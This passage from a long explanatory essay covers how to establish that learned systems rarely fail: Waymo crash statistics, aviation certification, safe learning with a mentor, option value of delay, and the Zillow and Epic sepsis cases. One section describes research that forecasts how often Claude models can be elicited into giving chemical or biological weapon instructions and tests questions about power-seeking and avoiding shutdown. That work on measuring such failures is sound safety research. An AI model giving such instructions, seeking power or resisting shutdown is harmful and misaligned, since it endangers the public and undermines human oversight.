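Waymo's total is less than 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but reaching that distance would show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers only if there had been no deaths. Waymo counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not publish a separate rate for them, because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. With no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and a single death would raise it to 1.7. The national rate of 1.09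 is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks, freeways and country roads.

Waymo may need fewer than 11 billion miles, because that estimate assumes a 20% improvement and larger improvements are much easier to detect. Suppose Waymo's true death rate is 80% below a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. After about 580 million miles, two deaths or fewer would be enough to show that the cars were safer, and there would be an 87% chance of seeing that few. Even at 2 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about three years.

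Until then, Waymo's effect on deaths has to be inferred from its injury record. In 2013, there was about one death for every 70 reported injuries on American roads. If the ratio is the same for Waymo, 82% fewer injuries should mean about 82% fewer deaths. But the ratio may be different for driverless cars. They could cause fewer deaths per injury if they brake early and never speed, or more if they avoid ordinary collisions but occasionally fail to see a particular kind of obstacle at full speed.

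Waymo has some evidence against the second possibility. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known causes of death, such as speeding, but it can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have, because the sample contains only crashes caused by people.

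### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers work to a much stricter target. Under the usual reading of the certification rules for large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours.

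Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible test could measure failure rates this low. They also argued that the problem remains even if separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority output.

Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if just 1% of the failures come from a mistake that both teams made, both versions will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. To show that shared failures are rare enough, the engineers would need the billions of hours of testing they hoped to avoid. The same objection applies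 to two neural networks trained on the same data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate and gives every possible rate equal weight. After t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is

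t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this is one half. After ten thousand good hours, there is therefore only an even chance that the next ten thousand will also be good, and about a one in 100,000 chance that the next billion will be. An engineer can be more confident than this only with strong reasons to trust the software before the test begins.

Aviation certification uses the way software was developed as evidence that it will rarely fail. Under the main software standard, DO-178C, developers must make more checks on how they specified, wrote and tested a program when the consequences of a fault are worse, but they need not measure its failure rate. For the most critical software, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and show that tests have exercised each condition that can change a decision. This limits complexity, since every piece of code must have a purpose.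 These checks do not prove that the program will fail less than once in a billion hours, but airliners have a good safety record with software developed in this way.

A neural network doesn't fit this method. No individual parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway", and testing every line of the program reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance proposing "learning assurance" instead. Developers define the conditions in which the model may operate, show that the training and test data cover them, and provide evidence that the model generalises within them. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and models whose parameters stay fixed after approval.

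In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a similar distinction between systems that finish learning before approval and systems that keep learning in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. Both agencies thus want evidence that a model can be trusted before it flies, much as DO-178C requires for ordinary software. Evidence about data coverage is a reasonable substitute for traceable code when a pilot can overrule the model, but it falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

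### When a clean record counts for less

Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's calculation in a December 2025 mailing-list message, which Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But he noted that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Learned systems regularly break both assumptions, so the calculations above are optimistic.

When a system moves somewhere new, the distribution of conditions it faces can shift. Waymo's five areas get little snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. Suppose a car has one fatal failure per 100 million miles in familiar conditions and 200 per 100 million in snow. If snow makes up 1% of its miles after an expansion, the overall rate rises from 1 to about 3 per 100 million, an increase that more driving in Phoenix would not have revealed.

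The trials are not fully independent either. If a fleet drives each stretch of road ten times in nearly identical conditions, and a car would fail on a given stretch either every time or never, then 275 million miles count as only 27.5 million independent miles. The upper bound on the failure rate is then ten times higher than the one calculated by treating every mile as independent.

Mileage is the wrong unit for a fault that hits every car at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one possible cause of crashes, and a faulty software update could have a similar effect. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so by the middle of 2026 it had been running for roughly 2,000 days. Even if there was no fleet-wide disaster in that time, the rule of three only shows that such days happen less than about once every 670 days. Doubling the number of cars would double both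 the mileage and the damage from such a disaster, but it wouldn't improve this bound.

The system also changes with each software release. Waymo adds up the miles from all its releases, which is like combining the trial results of several versions of a drug. The company thinks splitting the data would leave too little to analyse, and researchers often pool data from different manufacturers when they study safety features such as automatic braking. Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether each new release is ready.

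This matters more for deaths than for injuries. Suppose a release stays in service for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 16 at Waymo's average rate, so the company would soon notice if a release were as bad as a human driver. Human drivers would also have about five crashes with serious injuries, so a release with none would be reassuring. But 24 million miles without a death would only put the upper bound at 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the national rate, so any judgement about deaths has to rely on the records of earlier releases.

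Borrowing evidence from an old release is reasonable if the new one behaves like it, but a similar test score does not guarantee this. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data (2023)* explains that many models can predict equally well, although training produces only one of them. These models could behave very differently if conditions in use differ from those in training. In an invented example, two detectors each find 99.9% of the pedestrians in a test set where almost everyone is on a zebra crossing. One has learned to recognise people, while the other relies partly on the stripes and may miss someone crossing an unmarked road. A developer who retrains the first detector after years of safe driving could get the second, with the same test score.

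The human baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. If a company needs ten years to prove that its cars are as safe as today's drivers, human driving may be safer by then.

But Strigini's defence of the calculation was also conditional. The calculation shows how long a company must wait if accident-free driving is its *only* evidence. Engineers can also use simulations, knowledge of how the system works and data on less serious failures. It is hard to work out how much they can infer about a disaster that has never happened from a thousand minor failures or near misses.

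### Forecasting failures from near misses

Researchers can measure near misses more directly in language models than in most systems. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that don't appear in a small test.

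A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour. A tester who asks a question once learns only whether that answer was bad. The elicitation probability distinguishes a question with a one in a billion chance of a bad answer from one with a one in a hundred chance, even if both answers were fine when tested. If the bad behaviour is producing a specific sentence, a tester can calculate this probability without generating any answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive parts.

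Small probabilities add up. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The most dangerous queries are usually rare, so a small test will miss them. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous these queries will be from the most dangerous ones in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. It suggests that the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find them, should often lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers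 fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In an invented example, the worst query in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in a typical thousand has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Increasing the number of queries tenfold has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by another third.

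| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked each of the first thousand questions once would almost certainly see no bad answers. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 questions will probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. A malicious user who found that question could get a bad answer by asking it repeatedly.

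The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on several of its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

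The forecasts were useful but rough. On average, they were off by a factor of about 50 in estimating the probability of the worst query, while forecasts based on a bell curve were off by a factor of about 250. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but a minority were very wrong.

The direction of the mistakes matters for safety because underestimating the risk may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The line-fitting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its advantage was larger in forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen danger level that no test query had reached. The line-fitting method's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while those from the bell curve, which was fitted to ordinary queries, were wrong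 by a factor of thousands.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because that takes little computation. But a model could give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked each one for the key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecasts again beat the bell curve in most comparisons, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

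The method and the rule of three depend on different assumptions. After 1,000 safe answers, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate, which could mean 3 million failures in a billion queries. This bound is very loose, but it holds for any pattern of risk across the queries, as long as the test queries are a random sample of those in use. Jones and colleagues get a much sharper forecast from the same 1,000 queries by assuming that the most dangerous queries in use fall on the same line as the top ten in the test. If a few queries are dangerous for an unrelated reason, such as a hidden flaw that one odd phrase triggers, the forecast may miss them.

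The researchers tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had used, because checking them at the scale of real use would mean generating millions or billions more. They think the line would extend that far, which is possible but untested. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when a model refuses, so distribution shift undermines these forecasts as it does a driving record. Developers can also forecast only the bad behaviours they have thought to specify in advance.

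Testers can instead search for a query that makes the model fail. According to Jones and colleagues, such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, using queries from real users, so that the developer can refit the forecast line as those queries change. That would make the forecasts less vulnerable to distribution shift, and could give a developer time to withdraw a model before the first serious failure.

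## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

A developer who withdraws a model after its first serious failure may prevent a second one but can't undo the first. This hardly matters in advertising, but it matters a great deal if the failure kills a patient or deletes the only copy of a company's records. Trial and error works when the learner can still benefit from its errors after making them, and much of the mathematics of machine learning assumes that it can.

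### Regret and traps

Regret, the standard measure of learning by trial and error, is the total reward the best policy in hindsight would have earned minus the total the learner earned. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. No learner can avoid all regret unless it knows the best policy at the start, so researchers look for methods whose average regret per decision falls towards zero.

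Suppose a company has two advertisements, one worth 3 cents per impression and the other 2 cents, and doesn't know which is which. On the nth impression, there is a 1/√n probability that it shows the advertisement that currently looks worse. Otherwise it shows the one that looks better. Over T impressions, it makes about 2√T exploratory choices. Once the company has ranked the two correctly, each exploratory choice costs it one cent. Exploration then costs about 200 cents over 10,000 impressions, or 0.02 cents per impression, and about 2,000 cents over a million, or 0.002 cents per impression. The total cost keeps growing, but the average per impression falls towards zero. Because the company never stops exploring, it will also eventually correct a wrong early ranking.

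Now suppose that each exploratory choice has a one in 1,000 chance of ending all future reward. The chance that this has happened is 18% after 200 such choices and 86% after 2,000. Under the schedule that made average regret vanish, exploratory choices keep accumulating, so the chance approaches certainty. The company could stop exploring after a while, but it might then keep showing the worse advertisement permanently.

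Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, guessing gives an expected regret of about T/2 over T steps, so the average regret per step stays at one half however long the agent runs. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent gets its first useful evidence only after it has made the irreversible choice.

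Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that they can't happen. Some assume that someone regularly resets the learner, as when a program learning a video game starts again after losing. Others assume that the learner can always get from any situation to any other. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "low-stakes" setting makes a related assumption explicit. A less obvious method is to compare the learner only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent has no further regret once it is stuck where nothing it does makes any difference. This definition is legitimate, but it leaves out the harm done by getting stuck, which would matter to a hospital.

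Whether an error is irreversible can also depend on who is available to help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls it irreversible when a robot arm pushes an object off a table and can't retrieve it. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it learned with less practice and less outside help than existing methods. But a person can put the object back in a few seconds, so the robot can still learn by trial and error even if it sometimes drops things.

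### Asking instead of trying

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the assumption that mistakes are recoverable and give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Asking is a form of abstention in which the agent also learns from the answer. The payoff for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

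Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through every step, which is a much stricter standard than a good average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Regret in this setting is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, increases. Risk accumulates, but an agent that knows it has a long run ahead can be more careful from the start. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero, since otherwise the mentor might as well do the job.

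An agent that learned only about the exact inputs it had asked about would have to keep asking forever. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Here x is the current input, x′ is an earlier one, m gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm spot. If L were 0.02 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor had treated the smaller one would add at most 0.002 to the risk of catastrophe.

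The first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into sections and lets either of two actions be the safe one in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, so the danger changes gradually, as local generalisation requires.

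Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, and that L is 1. The wrong action then has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Because these small risks accumulate over so many decisions, its chance of getting through all million safely is about one in 77,000.

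The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary trial and error if catastrophes were impossible. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions limit how many arbitrary patterns of answers the policies can reproduce. The negative result exceeds this limit because its sections can have any pattern of safe actions and the number of sections keeps growing.

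The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. Every so often, it asks the mentor a question at random and lowers the weight of any policy that would have answered differently. To make a decision, it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action this policy recommends if the mentor has already chosen that action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the agent acts alone only within a distance d of an approved case. By local generalisation, each mistake adds at most L × d to the risk, so M mistakes add at most about M × L × d. For example, 100 mistakes that each add one in a million raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller d, which reduces the total added risk even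 though the agent makes more mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall towards zero as T grows.

This theorem concerns only safety, and the later paper extends it to useful work. The agent's actions now affect which situations come next, it cannot return from some of them, and nobody resets it. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same place and follow their own paths. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, regret grows at every later step.

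The proof splits this regret into two parts. The first is how much worse the agent's situations are than those the mentor would have reached, and the second is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would have been in the same situations. The second part is small because the agent nearly always acts as the mentor would. For the first part, the proof treats drifting away from the mentor's likely path as the danger, which is allowed because the safety guarantee holds for any danger that satisfies local generalisation. The regret is then at most T + 1 times the additional risk in the safety problem. Since that risk falls towards zero, the average regret does too.

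Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible situations. Earlier results for agents with a mentor covered a finite number, so an agent with enough time could ask the mentor about each one.

### How many questions it takes

This agent learns by asking its mentor, which takes the mentor's time, whereas the advertising company learns by making mistakes. If n numbers describe each situation, the later paper's bound on the number of questions over T decisions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing by T gives a bound on the share of decisions that need the mentor. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows how the bound scales but doesn't predict a real system's performance.

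| Numbers describing each situation | Share of questions in a million decisions | Share in a billion decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten measurements, halving the share requires about 4 million times as many decisions, because the agent needs an approved case near every situation it might meet. If ten cases cover one measurement, covering ten measurements at the same spacing takes 10 billion. The researchers describe the bounds as only barely good enough and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. A stored set of the mentor's past decisions might greatly reduce the number of questions, and real situations may differ in only a few ways that matter. But nobody has shown that a hospital or a car company could rely on this.

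The need for a reliable measure of similarity seems a more serious problem to me than the number of questions.

The algorithm has to compute distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one, the agent acts alone when it most needs help.

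The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. An agent that learns from a doctor who misses one deterioration in 50 will miss about as many. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Their current theory doesn't cover learning from bad but survivable experiences, such as a bout of food poisoning that makes someone more careful about what they eat, but they would like to model it.

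### The value of waiting

Sometimes no mentor knows the answer, but it will become clearer with time. The economists Arrow and Fisher analysed this situation for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that when development can't be reversed and people may later learn what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, because they can still build on it if it turns out to be worth little. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in the same year.

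The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment cannot be undone and waiting offers a chance to learn.

Suppose a company can deploy a system that will gain 10 with probability 0.9 and lose 60 with probability 0.1. Deploying now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

Alternatively, the company can spend 2 on waiting, find out which case it faces and deploy only if the system is good. Waiting is worth

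0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

Deployment passes the break-even rule because the expected benefit of 9 exceeds the expected cost of 6. But the rule compares deploying now with never deploying, and leaves out the option of deploying later.

If the company could withdraw a bad system and cap its loss at 5, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake. The system is no more accurate than before, and only the cost of reversing the decision has changed. In general, if p is the probability that the system is bad, H the loss if it is, and w the cost of waiting, the company should wait when

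p × H > w.

With these figures, the company should wait if the loss would exceed 20. The gain from a good system does not affect the comparison because the company gets it whether or not it waits, though waiting usually costs more when the system is more valuable.

Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve. If the company waited and learned nothing, it would spend 2 and then face the original gamble, leaving it with an expected value of 1. Learning raises this to 7, so the quasi-option value is 6. Dixit and Pindyck developed a different measure for investments, the net value of preserving. Here it is 7 minus the 3 expected from deploying at once, or 4. A manager deciding whether to wait needs the second figure, because the first leaves out what the company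 could have earned by deploying at once.

Waiting helps only if it can reveal the problem. Suppose the company runs a test while it waits, and the test passes every good system but catches only half of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 9 − 0.05 × 60 − 2, or 4, which is still better than the 3 from deploying now. If the test catches fewer than a third of bad systems, the company should deploy now or find a better test. A few hundred trials reveal almost nothing about a one-in-a-million failure, so delaying to run them would be hard to justify on these grounds.

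A company may also be able to deploy the system on a small scale first. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial rather than all or nothing. In the example, suppose the company tries the system on 5% of cases, learns whether it is good, and then expands or withdraws it. A bad system now costs 3 instead of 60, so the plan is worth 9 − 0.3 = 8.7 before counting any delay. If the pilot takes as long as waiting and also costs 2, its value falls to 6.7. That is slightly less than waiting but more than twice the value of a full launch, so a pilot is a good choice when only real use can reveal the fault.

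The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of cases. If a single bad case could cause the whole loss of 60, for instance through a fault that spreads from one computer to others, the pilot would be worth only 9 − 6 − 2 = 1, less than launching everywhere at once. Staged rollouts protect advertising companies only if the harm stays within the stage.

### One-way and two-way doors

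Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, drew a similar distinction for managers in his letter to shareholders about 2015, which Retail Week printed. He used "one-way door" for a consequential decision that is impossible or nearly impossible to reverse, and thought it needed slow, careful deliberation. If people can reverse a decision when they dislike the result, he called it a "two-way door" and thought an individual with good judgement or a small group should make it quickly. Bezos thought large organisations tended to use the slow process for both, which made them slow, too averse to risk and less inventive.

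A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like. He added that being wrong may cost less than people expect if they are good at correcting course. His advice depends mostly on this condition. In the example above, deploying at once is better than waiting if the company can withdraw at a cost of 5, but much worse if it can't withdraw at all.

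Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, wrote in Amazon's letter about 2024 that the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors, meaning they can be reversed. Neither he nor Bezos says how often managers misjudge which kind of decision they face, and there seems to be no good measurement of it. Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?* reprints a footnote in which Bezos acknowledges a bias in what people can observe, because companies that habitually rush through one-way doors die before they get large. Anyone who studies large companies will therefore see plenty of excessive caution and few examples of excessive haste.

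The example shows how much it matters to judge correctly whether a decision is reversible. Let m be the probability that a decision the company thinks it can reverse is really irreversible. Deploying now is then worth 8.5 × (1 − m) + 3 × m, which exceeds the value of waiting if m is below 27%. A rough judgement of reversibility is good enough for that. If the irreversible loss is 600 instead of 60, m has to be below 2.5%, which requires a more precise judgement.

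Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on whom it affects. A carmaker can replace faulty software overnight, but it can't bring back someone the faulty version killed. A manager who considers only whether the company can reverse its decision could fast-track a dangerous product.

### Lock-in through dependence

A decision can also become irreversible gradually, after a company has made it. Suppose the hospital with the deterioration alarm moves its experienced night nurses to other work because software now monitors the patients. The hospital can still switch off the software, but it can no longer fall back on the old standard of care, because new nurses may never have learned to spot the signs themselves.

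Bezos's letter contains some business examples of dependence, although he doesn't present them as one-way doors. He describes customers who disliked the cost and licensing terms of traditional commercial databases but often struggled to get the performance they needed from open alternatives. Netflix completed its move to Amazon's cloud about seven years after announcing it. Bezos also expected most companies eventually to stop running their own data centres. A company that has closed its data centres and lost the staff who ran them may need years to leave its cloud provider, even if it is free to do so.

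Suppose that the loss from withdrawing the system is 5 at launch and that dependence adds 5 every month. The loss reaches 20 after three months, when waiting would have been just as good, and the full 60 after 11 months. The company therefore has a two-way door only if it can find the fault within three months. It could find a broken payment system in time, but perhaps not a slow decline in its staff's skills.

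A company can pay to keep a deployment reversible. It might keep the old system running, rotate staff through the manual job or insist on data formats that a competitor's system can read. In the example, the company should be willing to spend up to 1.5 on such measures, since deploying with a cheap way out is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 7. These measures look wasteful while the new system works, so managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut them, and may not notice that they have made the decision to deploy hard to reverse.

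### When delay does the damage

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for the option of preventing it later. But he added that sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that taking precautions against every risk would mean forbidding every possible step, including doing nothing.

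Delaying deployment can also do irreversible harm. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving and halve the death rate for that share, each year of delay would mean about 1,600 more deaths at the 2013 rate. Spending on precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that some equipment has only one use, so a government that requires a company to buy it can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

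Precaution can also favour the status quo without justification. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes his principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep future choices open. These aims can conflict. Jassy writes of "closing windows" all around Amazon, meaning opportunities that competitors will take if the company is slow. Freezing the status quo would then give up a choice instead of preserving one. A company's fear of its competitors is weaker evidence than a count of road deaths, but the same reasoning applies.

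The objection is right about the costs of delay, but the calculation already includes them. If waiting costs 7 instead of 2, it is worth only 2, and the company should deploy now and accept the gamble. The objection shows that w shouldn't be treated as zero, but not that w is usually larger than p × H. In *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, replies that the two sides often carry unequal risks. It compares offshore drilling, which can cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, with saving energy, which it says has no appreciable risk. That seems too generous, since saving energy can be expensive, but the general point is sound. Sunstein doesn't really dispute it, since he also thinks it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster.

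Much of the remaining disagreement is about which harms deserve special treatment. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. Plaut and colleagues count a car crash as a catastrophe because no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for it. That is true for the people in the crash, but a society that loses some people on the roads every year can still compare death rates, improve the cars and change its mind, so it can give each death a very large weight in the expected cost. A trap is different because it also removes the chance to make those later decisions.

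Whether to delay a launch can depend on whether failure would forfeit only the system's own benefits or also destroy something that already exists. Suppose a system would add 1 a year for 50 years, and a year of further work would remove a small risk of permanent failure at launch. The delay would lose 1 in benefits. If failure would forfeit only the system's own benefits, the loss is 50, and the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. If failure would also destroy an existing service worth 10 a year, the loss over the same 50 years is 550, and the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.2%.

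## What happened when learned models were used in medicine, house buying and decisions about people?

Zillow, an American property website, could undo most of its house-buying mistakes by selling the houses. But it discovered the mistakes months later, after they had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes from their owners, make light repairs and resell them within a few months. Its website already showed a machine-learned estimate of each home's value, the Zestimate. An error in a Zestimate costs Zillow almost nothing when someone is only browsing. In early 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for eligible homes in some cities. An inspection still came before the final price, but an error in the estimate could now cost the company tens of thousands of dollars.

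Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 puts the Zestimate's median error at 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. At that year's average resale price of $387,600, those errors come to about $10,000 and $28,000, and half of the estimates were further off. When Zillow bought houses, it had more information than the website used, so its valuations may have been better, but it also had to forecast what each house would sell for several months later.

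A company that buys houses can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow bids on houses worth $400,000 each, offering $420,000 for half of them and $380,000 for the rest. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the houses it buys are overpriced, and it overpays by an average of $10,000 per house. Owners may also know about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that doesn't appear in the data.

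Errors in valuing individual houses tend to cancel out. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of $30,000, the average error over 10,000 houses has a standard deviation of $300. Errors in forecasting the whole market don't cancel out, because they are correlated across houses. A forecast that is 5 percentage points too high costs an average of about $19,000 per house, or about $190 million for 10,000 houses.

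Zillow also bought houses much faster than it learned what they were worth. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public, so it made more than three purchases for every sale it could use to check its forecasts. In mid-October it paused new offers and blamed a labour shortage. About two weeks later, it announced that it would stop flipping homes, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably because it had already agreed on the prices.

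The Zillow division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax for the full year, on revenue of $6 billion. The Real Deal (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest. About 2,000 people, a quarter of the staff, lost their jobs.

The baseline was not buying houses. Zillow's advertising and software business made $545 million before tax in the same year. The home-buying business had already lost $320 million in 2020, when it sold only 5,337 homes, so Zillow was expanding this use of its model before showing that the benefit per decision, B, was positive.

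Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". That is probably true, but it doesn't mean the model was solely to blame. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that managers who wanted to buy more homes had raised offers. A more cautious company could have used the same forecasts to buy a few hundred houses, waited for them to sell before buying more, and lost only a few million dollars.

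### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death within days. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to be warned of sepsis before doctors recognise it. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model to give this warning in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

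Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

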